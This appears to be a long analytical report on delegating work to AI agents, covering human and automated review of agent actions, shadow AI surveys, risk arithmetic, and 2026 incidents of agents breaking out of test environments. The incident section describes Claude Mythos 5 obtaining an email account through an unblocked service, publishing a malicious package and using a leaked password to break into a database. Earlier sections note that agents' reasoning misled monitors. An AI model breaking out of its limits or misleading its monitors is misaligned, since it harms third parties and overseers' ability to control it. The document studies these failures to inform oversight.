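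DORA recommends having a colleague who knows the code review each change, running automated tests on every change, and saving extra scrutiny for the riskiest ones. For the payments firm, that would mean sending a doubtful invoice to the person who ordered the goods and knows whether they arrived, rather than to a central approver who sees only that the form is complete.

Governments have also relied on human approval without testing it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that most of the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for instance, judged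 facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-scoring software, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people it recommended releasing.

Green also argued that these policies themselves cause harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the junior official who was supposed to catch the error. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval.

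Much of this evidence concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant released on bail will commit another crime. A clerk can compare an invoice with a delivery note, so human review should work better for payments than it did for bail decisions. Green is still right to demand evidence, because an organization that relies on a reviewer to make an agent safe should know roughly what share of bad actions that reviewer catches.

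### Letting software check the actions

AI companies have started to replace permission prompts with automated checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may reach outside its sandbox. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. If the second agent refuses, Codex has to find a safer approach or ask the user.

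Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Some actions skip this check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, where the user can see and reverse the changes. The classifier's quick first pass wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a more careful second pass over the flagged actions reduces that to 0.4%. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

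The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action. Anthropic's later investigation of break-ins by its models supports this choice, since the models' written reasoning misled monitors that read it.

If the same false-alarm rate held for payments, the firm would have four wrongly stopped payments a day, compared with 1,000 approval requests. But Anthropic built the check for software work, where the dangers include deleting files and leaking passwords. The check may be much worse at recognizing a fake invoice, so a firm should not assume an 89% catch rate until it has tried the check on its own past frauds.

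Results also vary with the test. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the cases it missed, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

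The programmer Simon Willison points out that even a catch rate of 89% lets 11% of dangerous actions through. For the payments firm, that would be about 28 harmful payments a year, costing roughly £275,000. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

An automated check can make human review worthwhile again by reducing what people have to read. Suppose software flags 20 payments a day that include 80% of the harmful ones, as in the earlier example. About one flagged payment in 25 is then harmful, so each review is worth £54 even if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the harmful payments they see. One reviewer could also spend 21 minutes on each flagged payment and would probably catch many more.

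### Approving a plan instead of each step

A person can also approve an agent's plan before the agent starts. If the payments agent grouped its 1,000 daily payments into 20 batches, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. A plan shows how the steps fit together, so the reviewer is more likely to notice that the agent would change a supplier's bank details and then pay that supplier.

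However, a plan leaves out the details. A reviewer may rightly approve a plan to pay all of this month's invoices from known suppliers, but a fake invoice in one supplier's name would still go through. The agent may also depart from the plan. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the practitioner expected.

Plan approval therefore works best if the payments system turns the plan into limits and enforces them. After a reviewer approves a batch of 50 payments totalling £90,000, the system can refuse a 51st payment, a higher total or an account not on the list. The reviewer judges whether the batch makes sense, and software checks each payment against the plan, a repetitive task that people do badly when tired.

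### Testing the reviewers

Organizations that keep human reviewers can test them with planted errors, as Anthropic's vendor did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this, along with rotating people between tasks and not letting people give approvals they benefit from. In the payments firm, this last rule would keep a manager whose bonus depends on fast delivery from approving rush payments to suppliers.

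Testing reviewers with planted errors takes little time. If each of the firm's five reviewers received one fake bad payment a day, the firm would lose about ten minutes of review time daily and have 100 results after four weeks. If the reviewers caught 14 of them, the firm could be fairly confident that their true catch rate was between about 8% and 22%. That would rule out the 59.6% that Yan's participants achieved, but it would not show whether the reviewers exceed the 15% break-even rate. The firm would also have to make sure that the system never sends a planted payment, even after a reviewer approves it.

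The results apply only to the kinds of error the firm thinks to plant. Reviewers who learn to spot the planted errors may catch all of them and still miss a new type of fraud.

### A dispute over humans in the loop

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He would let agents work and then report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk-management framework and continuous monitoring of the networks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

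Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping people in the loop. He thinks AI already poses a real security threat, and compared using it to giving a gun to a child, where "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Rojas is right that a small staff can't review every action properly, and giving one person the work of five would lead to approvals made in 25 seconds. But a lack of reviewers does not make an agent safe, and Rojas's conditions mostly concern network security. Meeting them would not reveal that an agent was wrongly rejecting farmers' applications, so someone would still have to check a sample of its decisions.

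Phogat's comparison is a good argument for holding someone responsible for what an agent does, but that person need not approve each action. In the payments firm, the head of accounts takes responsibility by signing the standing rule.

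## Where delegation goes when the approved route is slow

Suppose a clerk at the payments firm wants an AI agent to chase customers for overdue invoices, and the firm needs 12 weeks to review it. The clerk can wait, keep writing the reminders by hand, or use an unapproved agent. The unapproved agent would get access to customers and their accounts without the limits, records and checks that the review was supposed to produce.

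The clerk can lose a lot of time by waiting for approval. In *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, Lawrence describes an IBM-sponsored survey of 1,000 American office workers, nearly a third of whom estimated that AI saves them up to six hours a week. Someone who saves six hours a week would lose 72 hours during a 12-week review. The clerk would notice the loss every week without the firm's security team being aware of it.

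### Six routes

Employees can move work out of the approved channel in several ways, and some of them break no rule.

| Route | Invented example at the payments firm | What the firm's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | A clerk uses a private AI account to write to suppliers | At most, a visit to a website |
| Agent built by staff | An analyst connects a model to the shared mailbox | Emails under the analyst's name |
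| New feature in approved software | The accounting program's vendor adds an agent that can edit invoices | Edits by the accounting program |
| Contractor | An outside bookkeeper uses an agent to sort the firm's invoices | The finished accounts |
| Model run locally | A developer downloads a model to a work laptop | A large download |
| Advice followed unread | A clerk pays whatever a chatbot recommends | Payments by the clerk |

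The accounting program passed its review as a tool for storing and calculating figures. When the vendor adds an agent, an administrator may turn it on with one setting, or the vendor may turn it on by default. The agent can then change invoices without anyone having evaded review or decided that it should have that authority. Disciplining staff for using private accounts would not prevent this. The firm would have to check its existing software for new agent features.

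Contractors are hard to control for a different reason. The firm's rules bind an outside bookkeeper, for example, only if the contract includes them, and the firm sees only the bookkeeper's results. Even GSA's new clause for US government purchases generally does not cover AI that contractors use only internally.

A clerk who pays invoices on a chatbot's advice without reading them gives the chatbot real authority over payments, even though it has no access to the payments system. Rules about what agents may do don't affect this, because the clerk makes each payment.

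Organizations also loosen their own controls, for example when developers turn off permission prompts or officials waive a requirement, but the work then stays in a tool the organization can see.

### Chinese models inside American products

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that runs one on its own computers needs no contract with the developer, so it may skip vendor review, and no vendor's usage policy or monitoring restrains what the model does. Two advantages are that data can stay inside the company and the model changes only when the company changes it.

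In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove, and consider the models harder to trace.

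The investigation looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The committees reviewed internal evaluation records, so at least some of this use had probably gone through a company's own checks. Those checks don't help a customer who approves a product without knowing which model it contains.

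This is weak evidence that slow approval leads to hidden AI use. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the adoption of Chinese models to cost, customization and performance close to that of the best American models. A company that chose a Chinese model because it was cheap would probably have chosen it even if its security review had been fast.

The committees' recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which would list the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A buyer could use the list to spot a model it had never reviewed, provided the supplier knew and reported the model's origin. The ban is riskier on its own. The committees acknowledge that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want, so some contractors might keep using the same models under other names.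 The committees also recommend building an American alternative, which would give contractors less reason to hide the models they use.

### When friction raises total risk

Suppose employees give an approved agent 100 tasks, each with an expected harm of 1, for a total of 100. The firm then adds a slow approval step, which leads employees to stop giving the agent 40 of those tasks. They drop 20 and give the other 20 to an unapproved agent that is three times as risky. The expected harm is now 60 from the 60 tasks still given to the approved agent and 60 from the 20 given to the unapproved one, or 120 in total.

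The displacement share is the fraction of the tasks driven out by friction that reappear in an ungoverned channel. In this example it is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Call this share s, and suppose ungoverned use is k times as risky as approved use. Each task that leaves the approved channel takes away a risk of 1 and adds, on average, a risk of sk. If friction does nothing except drive tasks away, it lowers total risk only when

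s < 1/k.

With k at 3, friction backfires once more than a third of the displaced tasks reappear.

Friction may also make the remaining tasks safer. If review removes a fraction c of their risk, and friction drives away a fraction d of all tasks, total risk falls when

s < [1 + c(1 − d)/d]/k.

If review halves the risk of the 60 tasks that stay, they contribute 30 instead of 60, and the total falls to 90. Friction then lowers total risk whenever the displacement share is below about 58%, so it is worthwhile at 50%.

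Review quality therefore matters as much as the number of employees who avoid review. In this example, review has to remove a third of the remaining risk just to bring the total back to 100. If the firm's reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the total would be about 112. The table shows the highest displacement share at which friction still lowers total risk, assuming friction drives away 40% of tasks.

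| Riskiness of ungoverned use (k) | Review removes no risk | Review removes 13.6% | Review removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 67% | 80% | Any share |
| 2 times | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 times | 33% | 40% | 58% |
| 5 times | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| 10 times | 10% | 12% | 18% |

The calculation leaves out the value of the 20 tasks that employees dropped. It also treats those tasks as harmless, though people who do them by hand will make some mistakes. Both omissions make friction look better than it is.

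The value of k depends on the kind of harm. A private chatbot may be several times as likely as an approved one to leak customer data, because the firm has no contract with its vendor. But if the chatbot has no connection to the firm's bank, it can't send money to a fraudster, so k could be well below 1 for mistaken payments. An unapproved agent that works with an employee's password could be worse for both kinds of harm, and the firm might not find its mistakes for months.

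### What the surveys asked

Several companies have surveyed employees about unapproved AI. The main results are in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*; a BlackFog press release (2026); Janke's *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (2026), which covers PagerDuty's survey; and HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, which covers Lenovo's.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
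|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Software that controls logins and access | 492 office workers in seven countries, March 2026 | Having at some point used AI in their job "WITHOUT explicit approval" from the IT or security department | 52% |
| Janke, for PagerDuty | Software for handling IT failures | 1,250 office workers outside IT in four countries, April 2026 | Having used AI tools at work that they believed company policy did not permit | 66% |
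| BlackFog | Software against data theft | 2,000 employees in Britain and the US, November 2025 | Using AI tools at work that their employer had not sanctioned | 49% |
| HCAMag, on Lenovo | Computers and IT services | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Using AI without the IT department's oversight | One-fifth to one-third |

The percentages differ partly because Okta's 52% would include an employee who tried a chatbot once at a company with no AI policy, while PagerDuty's survey counted only people who thought they were breaking a rule. Among Okta's respondents, 24% used unapproved tools regularly, which is a better guide to how much work has moved to those tools.

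The samples also differ. Everyone in Okta's worker sample had used AI for work in the previous three months. If 80% of office workers use AI, as in the IBM survey, then 52% of users would be about 42% of all office workers. Janke describes the 66% once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI, so it is unclear how much that figure should be adjusted.

Lenovo's figure is lower and comes from the largest sample, but it is vague. Both HCAMag and Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* report it as a range and omit the question that was asked.

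In the IBM survey, only 22% of the office workers relied exclusively on AI tools from their employer. The rest did not necessarily break any rules, because many companies let staff use outside tools and the survey had no question about whether the respondents' employers did.

Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Okta tells readers to assume shadow AI exists and to look for it with Okta's discovery tool. BlackFog sells protection against the data leaks it warns about, and PagerDuty recommends moving staff to platforms with governance built in. At least Okta, PagerDuty, BlackFog and IBM used outside research firms for their surveys, but a sponsor can still influence the questions and choose which answers to publicize.

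Some employees may also hide their AI use. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that it isn't allowed. Employees may be franker in a stranger's online survey than with a manager, but probably not all of them are. The survey estimates could therefore be too low for this reason and too high for others. Still, they make it likely that unapproved use is common in large companies.

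### Chatbots and agents

Most of these figures are weak evidence about delegation, because they count the use of any AI tool. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot may leak it, but the chatbot has not acted for the company. Among BlackFog's respondents, 33% had shared research or data sets with unsanctioned tools, and 27% had shared employee data such as names or pay. These are serious privacy problems, but they can occur without any delegation to an AI agent.

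In an Okta survey, 68% of workers said they used AI agents. But the survey's examples of agents included Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, which many people use mainly to draft text or get code suggestions, so a worker who asked Copilot to summarize a meeting could truthfully have answered yes.

The closest figure for unapproved delegation comes from BlackFog's survey, in which 51% of employees said they had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval or oversight. A connected tool may be able to read a mailbox and perhaps send email from it. The 51% is slightly higher than the 49% who used unsanctioned tools, so some employees must have connected a tool their employer had approved. A firm that approves a chatbot but doesn't monitor how it is used could fail to notice that employees have turned it into an agent.

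Password sharing is another sign of unapproved delegation. Okta found that just over 20% of the workers who used unapproved tools (a little over 10% of all workers surveyed) had shared login credentials with an AI tool or agent. An agent could use those credentials to log in and act as the employee, while an ordinary chatbot can't do much with them.

Okta's results also allow a very rough guess at k. Of the workers who used unapproved tools, 39% had shared confidential company documents with AI, compared with 29% of all workers. This implies a share of about 18%, less than half as high, among workers who used only approved tools. For HR information, the same calculation gives about 26% of workers who used only approved tools, compared with 45% of those who used unapproved ones.

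If sharing such material were the only danger, these figures would put k at around 2, and friction that only drives tasks away would backfire if the displacement share exceeded 50%. But the figures compare people rather than tools, and employees who ignore one rule may be careless everywhere. They may also have given some of those documents to an approved tool. The figures show only whether someone ever shared a document, not how often or how much harm resulted. Okta's finding that 58% of executives reported an AI-related security incident or close call does not help, because it doesn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

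### Whether slow approval is the cause

A survey can show that employees use unapproved AI without showing that friction drove them to it. Okta came closest to asking whether it did. Among workers who gave reasons for using unapproved tools, 57% cited an approval process that was too slow or difficult, which would be about 30% of all workers surveyed.

Workers could give several reasons, however, and two others were more common than slow approval, with 80% saying that their own accounts were easier to use and 78% saying that their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Someone who gave all three reasons might have kept using a private account even if the company approved requests within a day. People may also blame a slow process rather than admit that they never asked. Only 6% said they had not known that they needed approval.

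Habit is a plausible alternative explanation for unapproved use. In PagerDuty's survey, 89% of those who used AI for their job had first used it outside work, so they already had an account, saved conversations and a tool they knew. For them, the approved tool has to be better than the familiar one. In Okta's survey, 49% of respondents who explained their unapproved use said the approved tools did not meet their needs.

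In other cases there is no approved route. Lenovo found that 22% of AI users had an employer that provided no AI tools, equal to the low end of its estimate for use without oversight. Faster approval would not help these employees unless their employer also provided tools.

Approving a tool would probably reduce unapproved use without ending it. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option, and an approved option would remove that excuse. But 34% admitted to using free versions of tools that their company had approved, perhaps because the company had not bought enough licences or because they were already logged in at home. Approval can also increase demand. In PagerDuty's survey, 40% gave their organization's introduction or approval of AI as one reason they adopted it at work.

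Punishment does not seem to deter people much. Of the employees in PagerDuty's survey who had used AI outside company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. Many may have stopped afterwards, but the survey would not show this because it asked whether people had ever broken the rules. However, 81% of respondents thought their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. BlackFog's findings give some reason to believe them, since 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

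Differences between countries are also hard to attribute to slow approval. Okta found unapproved AI use among 67% of American workers, but 31% in France and 32% in Germany. With perhaps 50 workers each from France and Germany, those two figures could easily be off by 13 percentage points, but the gap with the United States is too large to be chance. The survey can't show whether the gap reflects faster approval in Europe, stricter enforcement, less interest in AI or less willingness to admit to breaking rules.

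### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Better evidence would come from a restriction that began suddenly and for reasons unrelated to how the affected people worked. Italy's data protection authority imposed one on April 1, 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block lasted until late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, the code-sharing site, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before Italy's ban with the four after it, and subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy.

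The ban had no significant effect on Italian developers' overall output, although they became less likely to close issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting these developers or giving them faulty code that they struggled to correct.

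This result differs sharply from the first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that output fell by about 50% for two working days. That version used data on about 8,000 users, and the 50% figure covered only software releases by users affiliated with an organization, who had about a 2.4% chance of making a release on a given day. The later paper replaces that version, so the 50% figure is no longer a sound estimate of a ban's effect on output.

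Researchers still disagree about how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected output. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban reduced Italian developers' productivity by 8.7% immediately afterwards. The studies measure output differently, and some Italians kept using ChatGPT during the ban. If many did, both studies understate the effect of losing ChatGPT altogether.

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs of this. Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides users' locations, averaged about 9% higher that week. Use of the ordinary Tor network barely changed.

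A ban on a popular AI tool led some people to look for a way around it within one working day. This is stronger evidence than any of the surveys, because it records behaviour and the timing makes another cause unlikely. But it doesn't give a displacement share, because the figures cover all Italian internet users, not just developers, and a search doesn't show that someone went on to use ChatGPT. Calculating the share would require knowing how many tasks Italians gave ChatGPT before the ban and how many they continued to give it during the ban.

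Some of the displaced work probably went to permitted tools such as GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that remained available throughout the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people may have used workarounds mainly on private devices and home networks, because many employers prohibit them on company devices. In that case, an employer would have seen ChatGPT disappear from its network and might have concluded that the ban had worked.

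A national regulator's overnight block on a chatbot also differs from slow approval of an agent. The block took away a tool people already used, whereas employees waiting through a company's 12-week review of an agent may never have used it. People probably try harder to keep a tool they rely on than to get a new one early.

### Bankers and their phones

American financial firms provide a longer example from before AI agents. Securities law requires them to keep records of business communications, so staff are supposed to use channels that the firm can archive, but many used their own phones instead.

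In September 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. According to the SEC (2022), employees, including supervisors and senior executives, had routinely discussed business by text message on personal devices from January 2018 to September 2021, and the firms had not kept most of those messages. The firms gathered messages from the personal devices of a sample of their bankers and traders, and the SEC found failures at all 16.

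These firms had compliance departments, strict legal duties and a lot of money at stake, yet the practice lasted for years. A company with a short AI policy and no monitoring should not expect to do better. The supervisors' involvement matters especially, because it gave the people responsible for enforcing the rule a reason not to look for violations.

The case doesn't show how much of the texting the record rules caused. Most people text because it is quick and because the other person does, and bankers might have done so under looser rules too. There is no comparison group of similar firms without the duty to keep records. The fines also can't be used to estimate what share of messages moved off official channels, because the SEC did not report how many stayed.

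The SEC brought 95 such actions from fiscal year 2022 onwards, with $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million each on average. Under new leadership, the SEC (2026) now says it identified no direct harm to investors in these cases and that they were a poor use of its resources. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that possible changes to brokers' record-keeping duties are on the SEC's rulemaking agenda.

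If the current leadership is right, k was close to 1 for most of these messages and displacement did little damage. A lunch invitation is no more dangerous on a private phone than on a company one. But missing records make harm harder to find, so the lack of identified harm is less reassuring than it sounds. In 2022 the SEC thought the firms' failures had probably deprived it of evidence in other investigations. An unapproved agent is also more dangerous than an unrecorded message because, besides leaving no record on company systems, it can act on them.

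### Banning OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run on an employee's own machine. Okta says such an agent can execute commands, read files, move data between applications and remember earlier work. OpenClaw combines several of the routes in the table, since an employee can install it without buying anything and give it access through accounts they already have.

Most organizations' IT departments ban agent platforms like OpenClaw by default, according to *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a post on the project's own blog (Lin, 2026). Lin says organizations want stronger common standards for security, safety and governance before they fully adopt agents, and that use of continuously running agents remains limited almost a year after OpenClaw's launch.

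In September 2026, the project responded by announcing OpenClaw Enterprise, a free version with central controls for sensitive environments, which was still in development at the time. By refusing the original product, IT departments gave its developers a reason to build a safer one, which may eventually lower the risk for everyone who uses it. The displacement calculation leaves out this benefit of friction.

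Lin has an interest in describing a problem that the new product solves, and gives no figures for the bans or for how many employees ignored them. Limited official use could coexist with a lot of unofficial use, or the bans could be working well, because installing and connecting an agent takes more effort than opening a chatbot in a browser. That extra effort may make the displacement share lower for agents than for chatbots, even if the harm per displaced task is higher.

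### Measuring it inside one firm

A firm can easily count only one quantity in the displacement calculation, the number of tasks that remain in the approved channel, because its logs record them. Experiments have measured how many bad actions reviewers catch, though mostly in coding and simulated office work. The surveys, the Italian studies and the SEC cases provide no estimate of the displacement share, and no better estimate of k than the rough guess from Okta's figures.

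A firm could estimate its own displacement share by following up on requests that it refused or employees withdrew. If it asked about 100 such tasks and learned that employees had dropped 70 and given 30 to an unapproved tool, the share would be 30%. Getting honest answers would be difficult because employees may have broken a rule.

Researchers have an old method for this. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so no one can tell whether a particular "yes" is true. About half of all employees will say "yes" because of the coin. If 65% of 400 employees say "yes", the remaining 15% come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 30%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise, and here the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 39%.

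The firm could test whether slow approval causes unapproved use by giving an approved agent to a randomly chosen half of its departments and making the others wait a few months. If unapproved use fell from 30% to 15% in the departments with the agent and stayed at 30% elsewhere, the lack of an approved agent would account for about half of the unapproved use, and habit, preference or other causes for the rest. With 400 employees in each group, a difference of 15 percentage points would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

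Even without these measurements, the firm can judge which tasks could easily move to unapproved tools. A clerk can draft a reminder on any private account, so a 12-week wait for a drafting tool will probably push a lot of work onto private accounts and prevent little harm. Releasing a supplier payment requires access to the bank. If only the firm's own banking agent has that access, and the payments system enforces its limits, the clerk can't use an unapproved tool to release the payment. The firm can therefore take longer to approve payment delegation, provided it approves drafting tools quickly.

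## Whether delay buys useful oversight

The payments agent in the earlier example earns £500,000 a year, so a firm that spends nine months approving it gives up £375,000. People usually defend such a delay by saying it allows time for oversight. That is true only if friction slows delegation, problems with agents surface in the meantime, someone who can act on those problems hears of them, and the rules change before agents get more authority.

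These steps must all work, so a delay can fail even if each one is fairly likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that would cost the firm £20 million, and that friction holds the agent back. If the fault then has a 60% chance of surfacing, and the firm has a 60% chance of hearing about it and a 60% chance of acting in time, the delay prevents the loss in about 22% of cases where there is a fault. It saves £432,000 on average, slightly more than it costs. If each chance is 50%, the delay saves only £250,000, and the firm would have done better to start at once.

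### How far institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Invention can be fast, but they expect adoption to take decades in many fields, because people and organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to learn from early failures.

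Large organizations seem to be giving AI agents real authority much more slowly than they are gaining access to the models. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) reports a survey of 500 large organizations by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, 16% reported deployment across the whole enterprise, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. These are managers' own descriptions, and Infosys sells services to such companies.

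Barriers inside organizations that deploy AI agents do not slow the agents' developers. Some of the blocked work also moves to unapproved agents, which can raise total risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their view is conditional. In late 2025, they published a statement of common ground with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would not remain a normal technology if systems able to do nearly all human work arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is unsolved, and that AI systems should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. This last recommendation would be unnecessary if slow institutions were enough protection by themselves.

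### Break-ins that came to light in testing

Serious problems did surface in 2026. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins by its Claude models on July 30 and a fourth in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported another break-in on August 4, from a test in which the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

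Anthropic's four cases all came from exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the worst. To publish a malicious software package, the model needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried to find cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that the package site had not blocked, registered an account and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

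A firm that was still reviewing an agent in August could learn from the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 kept going through one obstacle after another, and it was not following a plan that anyone had approved or forbidden. A reviewer who had been satisfied that an agent had no email account of its own would now want to know whether it could get one. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. A payments firm with two similarly named suppliers has reason to test whether an agent would confuse them.

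But these break-ins surfaced because developers were running agents, and the firm's caution did nothing to bring them to light. If every organization waited, there would be few failures to learn from. The firm also has problems it won't find by waiting, such as an out-of-date supplier list, and no other organization will discover them for it. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, so these cases are also a poor guide to how often a payments agent would go wrong.

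### Seven months to find one of them

The fourth Anthropic case happened in January 2026. The company found it in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, and made it public in September. If a firm had begun a 12-week review in January, it would have finished months before the case was found, while a nine-month review would have ended about a month after the case became public.

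Disclosure has improved since. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it, and is setting up a regular reporting process with criteria for what it reports and when. It also signed an agreement that gives METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, which both sides can extend.

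An outside investigator may still be unable to show the public the evidence it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence. That is much better than publishing nothing, but a deployer still can't judge the reasoning for itself.

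### What developers, insurers and deployers changed

Developers changed the most. Anthropic says it has better isolated its test environments, added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include, for the first time, a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. It also found that the existing automated checks in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents.

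Newer models also behave better, though still not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A firm that waited for either of the latter two would have benefited somewhat from the delay. But Mythos 5 was an outlier, worse on several measures than other Claude models, so waiting for the latest model can also leave a firm with a more reckless one.

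Insurers responded within weeks by reviewing their cyber policies, but nobody has shown that this led a customer to restrict an agent.

The evidence is thinnest for deployers. Business Standard wrote in September that fear of rogue agents was leading firms to limit what agents can do, but the survey it relied on came out earlier in the year. The firms surveyed were already cautious, mainly because they lacked governance, access to data and clear accountability. Showing that the incidents changed anything would require comparing the same firms' permission settings in June and October.

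### A nine-month review of a changing agent

A long review can also end after the agent it assessed has been replaced. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest estimate of how fast agents are improving on tasks that are largely software work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It estimates that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

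Over a review lasting m months, the time horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6).

| Length of review | Growth in the time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

On this trend, the agents available to a firm would go from managing about five hours of work to managing 27 over a nine-month review ending in November 2026. That increase affects safety even if the permissions stay the same. Each of the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. An agent that gives up after an hour would probably never have reached the free email service.

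Much of a review remains valid when the model improves. The contract, where the vendor stores data and the agent's payment limit do not depend on how capable the model is. A limit enforced by the payments system also holds for a better model, as long as the model cannot find a way around the system. Evidence about how often the agent fails and what it will attempt does go out of date.

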